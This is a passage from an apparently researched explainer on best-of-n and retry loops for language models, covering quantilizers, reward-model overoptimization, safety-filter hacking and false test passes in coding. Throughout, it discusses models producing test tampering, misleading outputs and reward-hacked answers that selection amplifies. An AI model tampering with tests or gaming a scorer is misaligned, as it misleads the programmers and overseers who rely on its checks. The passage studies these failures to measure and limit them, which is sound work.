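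The last row is an impossible task, where the tests contradict each other and only functions that contain the tampering can pass. A loop with no retry limit will eventually return one. Here a retry limit does protect the programmer. With a limit of 100 attempts, the loop returns tampering 1 per cent of the time and otherwise stops without returning a function. More generally, a loop with a limit of K attempts returns a harmful output with probability at most Kd or d/p, whichever is smaller.

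The same counting applies to harm caused while the scaffold tests an output. A retry loop draws d/p harmful outputs on average, whether or not the check rejects them. If running a harmful output causes the damage, as it might for an agent with access to a live database, even a perfect check can't prevent it, because the check rejects the output only after running it.

### Quantilizers

Researchers in AI safety had already proposed limiting selection to get a guarantee of this kind. In *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described an agent that takes a random action from the top fraction q of some base distribution, rather than the best action it can find. The base distribution could be, for example, the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates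 the worry behind the proposal: a maximizer told to make money on the stock market would do so even if that meant causing a crash.

A retry loop whose check accepts exactly the top 1 per cent of outputs is a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Taylor's guarantee follows from the same arithmetic as above. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected amount of any harm that is never negative also grows by at most a factor of 1/q. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. The factor is 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01.

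Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy with such a guarantee. If no action's probability may rise by more than a factor of 1/q, you get the highest expected score by working down from the highest-scoring action, multiplying each probability by 1/q until the total reaches 1, and giving the remaining actions zero. *When to use quantilization* points out that simple imitation is the special case q = 1. Full optimization is the limit as q goes to 0, where the guarantee disappears.

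A programmer can't choose q with ordinary tests, because the task and the model determine the acceptance rate, which may be one in a million on a hard task. A scored check gives her more control. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) look for a version of best-of-n that doesn't get worse with more draws, and arrive at what is in effect a quantilizer. Their rule draws N outputs and returns a random one from the top N/M by score. With 1,000 draws and M = 100, it picks at random among the top ten. Even if the scorer gives test tampering the highest scores, the rule returns it at most 1 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent for best-of-1,000, and drawing a million outputs would not raise the 1 per cent limit.

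Their error bounds show the same difference. Let ε be how often the scorer ranks two ordinary outputs differently from the true standard. The part of the bound due to the scorer's mistakes grows roughly as Nε for best-of-n and as Mε for the modified rule. But the modified rule requires someone to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual method wherever people can tune n instead.

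MIRI lists weaknesses of quantilizers that carry over to loops. The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and a hundred times a small harm may still be a lot. Quantilizers also behave badly when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad results, because the rule can multiply the harm without multiplying the benefit that balanced it. They do badly in repeated games too. If a harm requires two particular actions in a row, and the agent quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.1, the combination can become 100 times as likely, rather than 10 times. A project made of fifty separately selected pieces of code can have the same problem when the damage comes from how the pieces fit together.

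### Selection compared with reinforcement learning

Developers can also push a model toward high scores by training it. A common method is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which looks for the distribution π with the highest value of

(average score under π) − β·KL(π from base)

where β sets how much drift costs. The solution multiplies the base probability of each output by e^(score/β) and rescales so that everything adds up to 1. With β = 1, an output that scores two points higher than another gains on it by a factor of e², or 7.4. Best-of-n multiplies by n·uⁿ⁻¹ instead, so it uses only the ranking. Doubling every score changes what reinforcement learning produces and leaves best-of-n as it was.

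The two methods nevertheless perform similarly. In the example with three outputs, Beirami and colleagues found that the methods produced visibly different distributions but won about equally often at the same KL divergence. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) explained part of this in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. They proved that, as outputs grow longer, best-of-n with n = e^Δ approaches the best solution that reinforcement learning can reach with a KL budget of Δ. Their proof assumes that the model picks each word independently and that the score is a sum over words, neither of which holds for real models. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) relaxed both assumptions in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, letting each word depend on a fixed window of earlier words and the score depend on neighbouring contexts. The gap per word between the two methods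 still goes to zero. They also showed that, for single-step outputs, the methods agree exactly only if the scores follow an exponential curve that rises to a maximum and stops.

So a programmer who runs best-of-n is doing something like mild reinforcement learning, but she has to repeat the sampling for every answer. The resemblance fails for rare outputs, however. Suppose the scorer gives 1 point to the tampering that appears once in 10,000 calls and 0 to everything else. Best-of-100 returns the tampering 1 per cent of the time. Ideal reinforcement learning with a KL budget of 3.6 nats, the figure for 100 attempts in the first table, would produce it about 47 per cent of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because such a score is not a sum over many words. But two systems with the same KL budget can have very different risks of a rare disaster, because best-of-n limits how much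 the probability of each output can rise, while a KL budget limits only an average over outputs.

### Outputs and loops that escape the limits

The limits are weak for outputs that are already common. If one in twenty of the model's emails contains a false deletion warning, the limit on how often best-of-20 returns one is 20 × 5 = 100 per cent, which rules nothing out. If emails with the warning score highest, the loop will return one 64 per cent of the time.

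Applying the limits correctly requires a d that covers every email that misleads in any way. Checking how often one known bad output appears among the model's single answers does not measure this. Any particular misleading email is so rare that a hundred attempts will not make it likely, but if misleading people is what brings in renewals, selection makes all misleading emails more likely together. A harm that most high-scoring outputs share will appear in most of what the loop returns.

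The limits also assume that attempts are independent, but in a feedback loop they aren't. The probability of returning a harmful output is still at most the sum of the chances at each attempt, but a message identifying the failed test could raise the chance at the next attempt from one in 10,000 to one in ten. Sriraman and Block leave such adaptive sampling to future work. Any useful limit for it must account for how much information the check sends back.

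Loops that build on their best result so far can select much more strongly than independent attempts that use the same number of model calls. Suppose a scaffold draws ten variants of a program, keeps the best, draws ten variants of that, and continues for ten rounds. Each round can make a particular kind of change up to ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten changes can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be without selection. Picking the best of a hundred independent attempts also takes a hundred calls, but it can make any output at most 100 times as likely. The KL divergence from sampling without selection is at most about 14 nats for the ten rounds and 3.6 nats for best-of-100.

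## Experiments in picking the answer a learned scorer likes best

Best-of-n reliably raises the score, but how much it raises quality depends on what else affects the score. Much besides quality affects a reward model's score, because the model is a neural network fitted to a limited number of comparisons.

### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus random noise, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top answer scores about 3.5. Only about half of that, 1.8, is true quality, and the rest is luck. In auctions, this effect is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

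Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and noise both average zero, an answer with score s has an expected quality of

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the noise has three times the variance of the quality, only a quarter of the winning score reflects quality, so the best of 100 scores 5 but is worth 1.25. More draws still help. With equal variances, the best of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. Noise of this kind makes the loop's results worth less than their scores, but increasing n never makes them worse.

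That changes if extreme errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a rule that accepts any output scoring above a threshold, as a retry-until-pass loop does with a learned scorer. It proves that if the scorer's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of accepted outputs falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises.

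For example, let quality be standard normal, and let the chance that the error exceeds x be 1/x² for any x above 1:

| Threshold | Outputs accepted | Average quality of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.02 |

A good answer can score 4 with a modest scoring error, but a score of 100 requires an enormous one, and the answer's quality then has little effect on the score.

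For thin-tailed errors, however, Kwa and colleagues prove that raising the threshold raises average quality without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit. Errors are thin-tailed if large ones die out faster than any exponential, as they do in a bell curve. To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked roughly normally distributed. They then ran an automated search for token sequences with extreme scores. The best sequence it found scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but was so improbable (about one in e¹³⁴⁰) that no retry loop would ever draw it. This suggests that the errors in those two models are thin-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues expect that future scorers may be different.

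They also say that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice, which matters more. When errors are independent of quality, a better answer always has a better chance of winning, so picking the top-scoring answer does at least as well on average as taking one at random. It can do worse only if the scorer's largest overestimates are on bad answers.

### A large scorer in place of people

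Measuring true quality over thousands of draws would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxy scorers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these choices. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the winning answers.

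As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, the curve

gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

fitted the results well. The coefficient α sets how fast the score climbs at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the decline is slow when measured in draws. If the gain peaked at 100 draws, the formula implies that it would take about five million to lose all of it. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted a later run that went up to 60,000.

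Normally distributed noise alone can't produce this curve, because a higher proxy score would then always mean a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike any in the scorer's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the scorer would learn to reward length, and strong selection would return answers so long that extra length no longer helped. In other experiments, the researchers had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

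Larger proxies did better, and β shrank smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Training on four times as many comparisons, using each once, helped a lot, but repeating the original set four times gained nothing.

Improving the model that wrote the answers did not have the same effect. The larger writer, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller writer's, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. Because the experiment covered only two sizes of writer, this is weak evidence that a better model doesn't make a flawed scorer safer to select on.

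### Stopping at the peak

If quality rises and then falls, the obvious remedy is to stop at the top. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work out when there is a single top to find. As in the mathematics of best-of-n, they replace each score by its percentile u in the base distribution. If r(u) is the average true quality of outputs at that percentile, best-of-n delivers an average quality of

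∫ r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1

Suppose a scorer ranks the bottom 95 per cent of outputs perfectly, so that an output at quantile u of its ranking has quality r(u) = u, but the 5 per cent it scores highest are worthless. Average quality is 0.45 for a single draw, peaks at 0.62 for best-of-4, then falls to 0.52 for best-of-10 and 0.07 for best-of-50.

According to their theorem, as selection gets stronger, true quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. As printed, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose the only good outputs, each worth 1, lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles and between the 97th and 98th. Average quality is then 0.21 at n = 1, 0.22 at n = 2, 0.09 at n = 10, 0.15 at n = 40 and 0.09 at n = 100, so it turns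 three times. The conclusion holds when r(u) turns at most once, as it does for the scorer with the worthless top 5 per cent.

Khalaf and colleagues use the result in a procedure called HedgeTune. The user collects a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores, and HedgeTune solves for the n where the curve's slope is zero. It can also tune two softer rules. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so λ = 0 ignores the scores and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson makes the number of draws random. When scores are evenly spread, its output distribution is within 0.007 nats of the one that ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce.

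The tests of these rules used small trained scorers, with another reward model as the gold scorer and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In runs where the gold score rose and then fell, the tuned settings reached the peak and avoided the fall. In runs where the proxy disagreed with the gold scorer from the start, the best setting was not to select at all.

HedgeTune requires true scores for its calibration sample, but the user began with a proxy because true scores were scarce. A more expensive model or a batch of human ratings might supply enough of them. Even so, an n that is right on average can be wrong for a particular prompt, and a loop cannot detect from proxy scores alone that it has passed the peak in true score.

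### Coverage and pessimism

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that no selection rule can guarantee an average true reward closer to an ideal model's than a constant times √(C·ε²). Here ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the base model's ordinary outputs. C is the coverage coefficient, which is larger when the base model is less likely to produce the answers the user wants. If an ideal model would always give a certain answer, and the base model gives it on one call in 50, C is 50.

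For best-of-N, leaving out constants and logarithms, the guaranteed shortfall is

C/N + √(N·ε²)

The C/N part shrinks because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other part grows because more draws are also more likely to include rare outputs, and a scorer with a small average error can still be badly wrong about those. For example, best-of-10,000 can return the test tampering 63 per cent of the time, although it appears only once in 10,000 calls. A scorer that marks from 0 to 1, and whose only mistake is to give the tampering full marks instead of none, has a mean squared error of just 0.0001. Even with the best choice of N, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the theoretical limit shrinks in proportion to ε. When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times larger.

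Huang and colleagues propose pessimism as a remedy, which means trusting a high score less when outputs that score so high are rare. Their rule multiplies each output's probability under the base model by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below λ. The user picks β, and the program finds the λ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.02, then λ is 0.8. The loop then almost never returns anything scoring below 0.8, and even a perfect score makes an output at most ten times as likely as before. More draws help the program approximate this distribution more closely, but they don't move the distribution further from the base model.

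The researchers compared the two rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, using the small model Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer, with a margin of about one either way:

| Scorer | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
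| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest scorer, choosing the best of 8,192 answers was worse than taking one at random. Independent noise can't explain that, so this scorer must have given some of its highest scores to wrong answers. The pessimistic rule prevented the loss but hardly improved on a single answer. With the two largest scorers, the rule made no clear difference. The comparison somewhat favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers used the best β they found but kept N fixed at 8,192. Sriraman and Block point out that in these experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the pessimistic rule or needed fewer samples.

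Sriraman and Block also argue that Huang and colleagues' conclusion that best-of-N is suboptimal depends on how they set up the problem. Sriraman and Block change three assumptions. They measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer beats a fresh one, instead of by average true reward. They measure the scorer's error by how often it misranks a pair of ordinary outputs, instead of by squared error. They also measure coverage differently, counting only the part of the ideal model's distribution where outputs are more than M times as likely as under the base model. Under these assumptions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any rule can be, up to a logarithmic factor, and the pessimistic rule can be much worse.

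The two papers are compatible. Proofs that best-of-N does badly on average reward rely on rare outputs whose true reward differs greatly from their score. Such outputs change the average a lot but hardly affect a win rate. Sriraman and Block have a good case for using win rate in ordinary chat, where people say which of two answers they prefer and nobody observes a true numerical reward. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, while best-of-N uses only their ranking. But a win rate counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as a slightly dull one. A user who fears rare disasters has more reason to look at average reward, if someone can quantify the harm.

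### Sampling instead of maximizing

Pessimism works because it targets a fixed distribution rather than the highest score. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) applies the same idea to the e^(score/β) weighting that is the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n approximates this weighting with a β that shrinks roughly as 1/√(2 log n), so each increase in n gives more weight to the score. Its method, QAlign, holds β fixed and uses extra compute only to get closer to that target.

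QAlign starts with one answer, cuts it at a random point and has the model rewrite everything after the cut. If the old and new versions are the same length, QAlign always accepts the new one when its score is at least as high, and accepts it 37 per cent of the time when its score is one point lower and β is 1. Over many rounds, the distribution of its answers approaches the target distribution. QAlign then returns the most common final answer instead of the one with the highest score.

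With a general-purpose scorer and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, QAlign made fewer errors across five benchmarks than best-of-n, majority voting, or a version of the model trained on the same preference data. QAlign also takes a vote at the end, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the fixed target. But Faria and Smith found that it also did better than weighted majority voting, which uses the scores to combine independent samples.

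Other researchers keep a strong selection rule and try to improve the score instead. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models and calibrates the weight of each. This reduced reward hacking on visual questions and mathematics while preserving performance.

### When the best of the batch is still bad

All these rules rank outputs against each other, so they can't detect when every output in the batch is bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trained a scorer on choices in which the labeller could also reject both answers. A score above zero then means that an answer is acceptable, not just better than the other one.

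The experiment used 1,000 openings of film reviews, which a model with 270 million parameters had to continue in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true judgments. With one draw per prompt, the scorer passed 104 continuations that the classifier judged unacceptable, and with the best of 32, it passed 210. Average true quality still rose, because extra draws found better reviews on easy prompts. On hard prompts, where nearly every continuation was bad, they gave the scorer more chances to make a mistake.

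The remedy is to raise the acceptance threshold as the number of draws grows. Suppose the threshold is zero and 95 per cent of outputs on hard prompts score below it. A single draw passes 5 per cent of the time, but the best of 32 passes 81 per cent of the time. To bring that back to 5 per cent, the threshold has to rise to about the 99.8th percentile of scores on such prompts. Rho and Lee set their thresholds this way. Their program drew 16 continuations, stopped if the best one passed, and otherwise drew 16 more; it could return nothing if none passed. False acceptances fell from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The model and task were very simple, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the mechanism doesn't depend on either.

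A separate safety filter that rejects bad answers before the scorer ranks the rest may not solve the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) examines what happens when such a filter lets through a few unsafe answers. If the unsafe answers' scores have a heavier upper tail than the safe answers' scores, the top-scoring answer will almost always be unsafe once enough answers are sampled, however few unsafe ones the filter admits.

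In a simulation, 39 per cent of outputs were safe and passed the filter, 1 per cent were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The unsafe outputs that passed were worse on average than the safe ones, but their scores were five times as noisy. The selected output was unsafe 2.3 per cent of the time with one draw and 99.96 per cent of the time with 8,192 draws.

The effect was smaller with real models. The researchers took 714 harmful requests from standard safety tests and drew 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Llama Guard, a widely used safety model, filtered the responses. A reward model called Beaver selected the winner, and a third model, the HarmBench classifier, classified the winner as safe or unsafe. Among cases where at least one response passed the filter, the share of unsafe winners rose from 9.1 per cent with one draw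 to 13.4 per cent with 256.

The researchers then replaced Beaver with a reward model called Skywork and kept everything else the same, including the 256 responses and the filter's decisions. The share of unsafe winners fell to 6.8 per cent. In 1.6 per cent of cases, only unsafe responses had passed the filter, so any scorer would have picked one. The difference between the scorers came from cases where both safe and unsafe responses had passed and the scorer picked an unsafe one. These made up 11.7 per cent of all cases with Beaver and 5.3 per cent with Skywork.

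Neither the filter's error rate nor an ordinary accuracy figure for the scorer is enough to predict how safe the whole loop is. A developer would have to run the two together at the intended n and check how often the winner is unsafe. With Beaver, a pessimistic rule kept the rate of unsafe winners closer to the filter's own error rate. With Skywork, the rule's rate was 8.7 per cent, worse than plain best-of-n, because Skywork was ranking safe answers higher and the rule held back from the top scores. Wachi and colleagues studied only independent draws. They suspect that a loop that uses earlier scores to steer later attempts could amplify the filter's errors more, but they didn't test one.

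### What a gold scorer can show about people

Much of this evidence uses one model to judge what another model selected, which has the advantage that the judge can be perfectly consistent. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold scorer always picked the answer to which it gave the higher score. The proxies learned from 90,000 such choices and still failed under strong selection. So the downturn can occur without careless or inconsistent labellers, just because a model has learned somebody's standard imperfectly from examples. The GSM8K results support this without a gold scorer, since they use an answer key.

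A gold scorer is much less useful for finding where human ratings would peak. Gao and colleagues built the gold scorer and the proxies on the same GPT-3 architecture and warn that correlation between reward models may keep their results from carrying over to real settings. If both models overrate a confident tone, selecting on the proxy will raise the gold score even when human readers see no improvement. The gold score would then peak later and higher than human ratings.

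The setup also leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want, which matters when a person's reaction is the check. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. A gold scorer trained on those judgments would give the trick a high score, and an experiment that treated its scores as the truth would record the trick as an improvement.

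## Experiments in retrying independently until a test passes

A test that only passes or fails an answer gives the loop no score to maximize, so extra retries on a given task make the accepted answers neither better nor worse. If the test accepts some wrong answers, a fixed share of the answers the loop returns for that task will be wrong, and that share is larger on tasks where the model is less often right.

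### A ceiling that depends on the task

Let p now be the chance that a single attempt is right, rather than the chance that it passes. Right answers pass with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability tp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). So a loop with no retry limit returns a right answer with probability

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

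Suppose the test accepts every right answer (t = 1) and only 2 per cent of wrong ones (f = 0.02):

| Attempts that are right (p) | Accepted answers that are right | Average attempts until a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 2 |
| 10% | 85% | 8 |
| 1% | 34% | 34 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 48 |

The same test is reliable on the easiest of these tasks but misleading on the two hardest. This also happens in screening for rare diseases, where most of an accurate test's positive results can come from healthy people.

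A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, the pass rate of right answers divided by that of wrong ones, which is 50 here. Even odds become 50 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 50 to 99. Wrongly rejecting half of the right answers would halve the multiplier, as would doubling f. If f is zero, as it nearly is for a proof checker, wrong rejections only make the loop run longer.

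Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a version for a loop that stops after N attempts. Write s for the chance that an attempt passes, tp + f(1 − p). The loop returns a right answer with probability

(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

which is the ceiling multiplied by the chance that anything passes. With p at 1 per cent and a limit of 20 attempts, the loop returns a right answer 15 per cent of the time, a wrong one 30 per cent of the time, and nothing in the other 55 per cent.

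### The hope behind repeated sampling

Much of the enthusiasm for retrying comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Coverage kept rising with more attempts for nearly every model and task tested. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02 per cent of a set of programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt.

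Retrying could also save money. With the same agent software, five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of the issues for about $11 in total, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24 per cent for $39.

Coverage helps a user only if something can pick out the right answer. On competition mathematics, where no automatic test was available, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. The researchers tried choosing the most common answer, the answer that a reward model scored highest, and a combination of the two. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent correct. Majority voting can't select a right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model didn't pick it out either.

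For programming tasks, Brown and colleagues counted an issue as solved if any attempt passed its tests, so the 56 per cent would include any issues for which only incorrect patches passed. They checked the tests for faults and found that, on 11.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite issues, rerunning the tests on the same patch gave different results. Leaving those issues out hardly changed the overall result. Unstable tests are a particular hazard for a retry loop because each wrong patch is another chance to pass by luck.

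### Judging the loop by tests it never saw

Finding out how many passing programs are wrong requires a check other than the loop's own test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) did this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. They used the few standard unit tests that come with each exercise as the loop's test, and counted programs as correct if they passed the much larger test suites that other researchers had written for the same exercises. They had 200 programs per HumanEval exercise for most models, and at least 50 per MBPP exercise. They dropped exercises where the larger suite looked faulty.

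The less often a model was right on a single attempt, the larger its share of false acceptances, meaning passing programs that failed the larger suite. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families. If a weak model's accepted programs are right less often than a strong model's single attempts, no number of retries will let the weak model match the strong model's single-attempt accuracy. Several of the models tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

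The models in this experiment never saw the test results, so they could not adapt to them. When the researchers read ten of the false acceptances, they found ordinary bugs. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. Another sorted a list of number words but dropped the duplicates. Stroebl and colleagues also found that falsely accepted programs followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did, although the tests did not check these things.

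They then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does damage. Returning a right program earned 1 point, accepting a wrong one lost a fixed number of points, and returning nothing scored 0. The score did not count computation. When the penalty for a wrong program was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

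This result is compatible with rising coverage. If wrong answers do no harm, as Brown and colleagues in effect assumed, another attempt can only help. The two papers differ over how much harm an unnoticed wrong answer does, which depends on the use. A bug may matter less than the time saved in a throwaway script, but far more in a payment system.

### Why late passes are worse

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of passes that were false rose with the number of attempts. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. The loop finishes the easy ones within a few attempts, so the tasks still running are mostly hard, and on hard tasks a larger share of passes are false. On any one task, the chance that a pass is false stays the same, because each attempt starts afresh.

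Their appendix models this with two kinds of task, using figures from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. On 58 per cent of tasks the model is right 87 per cent of the time, and on the rest it is right 13 per cent of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These settings imply:

| First pass comes on attempt | Chance that the task is a hard one, before that attempt | Passes that are false |
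|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 62% |

About 4 per cent of passes are false on every easy task and 63 per cent on every hard one, whichever attempt passes, so only the mix of easy and hard tasks changes between attempts. If a false pass loses as many points as a correct program earns, the first attempt adds 0.45 points on average, the second adds 0.02, and the third subtracts 0.01. If a false pass loses four times as many, even the second attempt lowers the average score.

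Real tasks vary in difficulty at least as much. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems in one mathematics set 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 per cent of them, but they solve only 61 per cent because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

The decline was faster for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why. False acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B and only gradually for the Code Llama models. A limit that works for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

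### Newer models and longer tests

These models and exercises are old. GPT-4o, the strongest model compared, came out in 2024, and HumanEval and MBPP consist of short functions that current models mostly get right on the first attempt, so p is now close to 1 and the ceiling hardly matters. But people give better models harder work, and p is low again on tasks a model can barely do.

The other quantity in the formula, f, may have got worse. Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs from Stroebl and colleagues and measured how often each model's wrong programs passed the standard tests. The rate was higher for more capable models, rising from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31 per cent for GPT-4o, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes that a short test is less likely to detect.

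This is consistent with the finding that weaker models have more false acceptances among their passing programs. A strong model makes so few mistakes that even if many of them pass, they are a small share of what passes. For example, a model that is right 87 per cent of the time, with f at 31 per cent, has a ceiling of 96 per cent. If it kept the same f on a task where it was right only 10 per cent of the time, the ceiling would be 26 per cent, compared with 88 per cent with Vicuna's f. So a programmer who moves to a better model and harder tasks can't assume her tests are as reliable as before.

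She can sometimes fix this by adjusting the threshold for passing, but only if the check gives a score rather than just a pass or fail. Iyengar found that, for 16 of 19 reward models, a larger Llama model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than a smaller one's. The difference disappeared when the threshold was set separately for each Llama model so that 90 per cent of its right answers passed.

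Adding tests helps less than one might expect, because wrong programs that pass one test tend to pass others too. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) ran randomly chosen tests on contest programs written by two small Qwen models. For the smaller model, 86 per cent of the wrong programs passed one test, and 60 per cent passed ten. If the tests caught mistakes independently, only 23 per cent would have passed all ten.

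Larger programming tasks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports that people had screened for quality, uses tests written by the projects' developers. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests to cover code that the originals didn't exercise and to catch plausible but wrong patches that they let through. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20 per cent. Some of those patches may be fine, because a stricter test can lower t as well as f. Before its main evaluation, *SWE-ABS* found 53 tasks where its new tests required behaviour specific to the reference solution, and revised or removed those tests.

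*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of another coding benchmark that found 28 defects in its checks. Of these, 24 caused a check to reject good work and only two caused one to accept bad work. An audit is likely to find more wrong rejections than false acceptances, because people look into failures and a false acceptance looks like success, so the low count doesn't show that false acceptances are rare.

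Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Iyengar ran 80,403 contest programs and found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks, but many on a few. Stroebl and colleagues found that on 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises, fewer than 90 per cent of passing programs were correct, and that these exercises accounted for most of the effect. So unlimited retries are safe on many tasks, but nothing inside the loop shows which tasks have good tests.

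### When a model writes the tests

Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what would happen with tests written by models, which programmers increasingly rely on. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, studied one way model-written tests can go wrong. They added a false statement to a programming task without changing what the right program should do. For example, a request to find the smallest number in a list could include the false statement that lists always arrive sorted. A model might then write a program that returns the first number. In another call, a model given the same statement might write tests that use only sorted lists, and the program would pass them all.

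The researchers drew 64 programs per task, selected one using model-written tests, and judged it with hidden tests. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval, the selected program was right on 86 per cent of tasks, but only 72 per cent when the instructions for writing both programs and tests contained a false statement. The share of tasks where the loop picked a wrong program when a right one was available rose from 5 to 12 per cent. In a separate measurement, the share of model-written tests with an input that contradicted the false statement fell by 19 percentage points. When the researchers kept the same 64 programs but removed the statement from the instructions for writing tests, the loop passed over right programs less often. The models are again old, but a better model would still have to notice the error in the instructions for itself.

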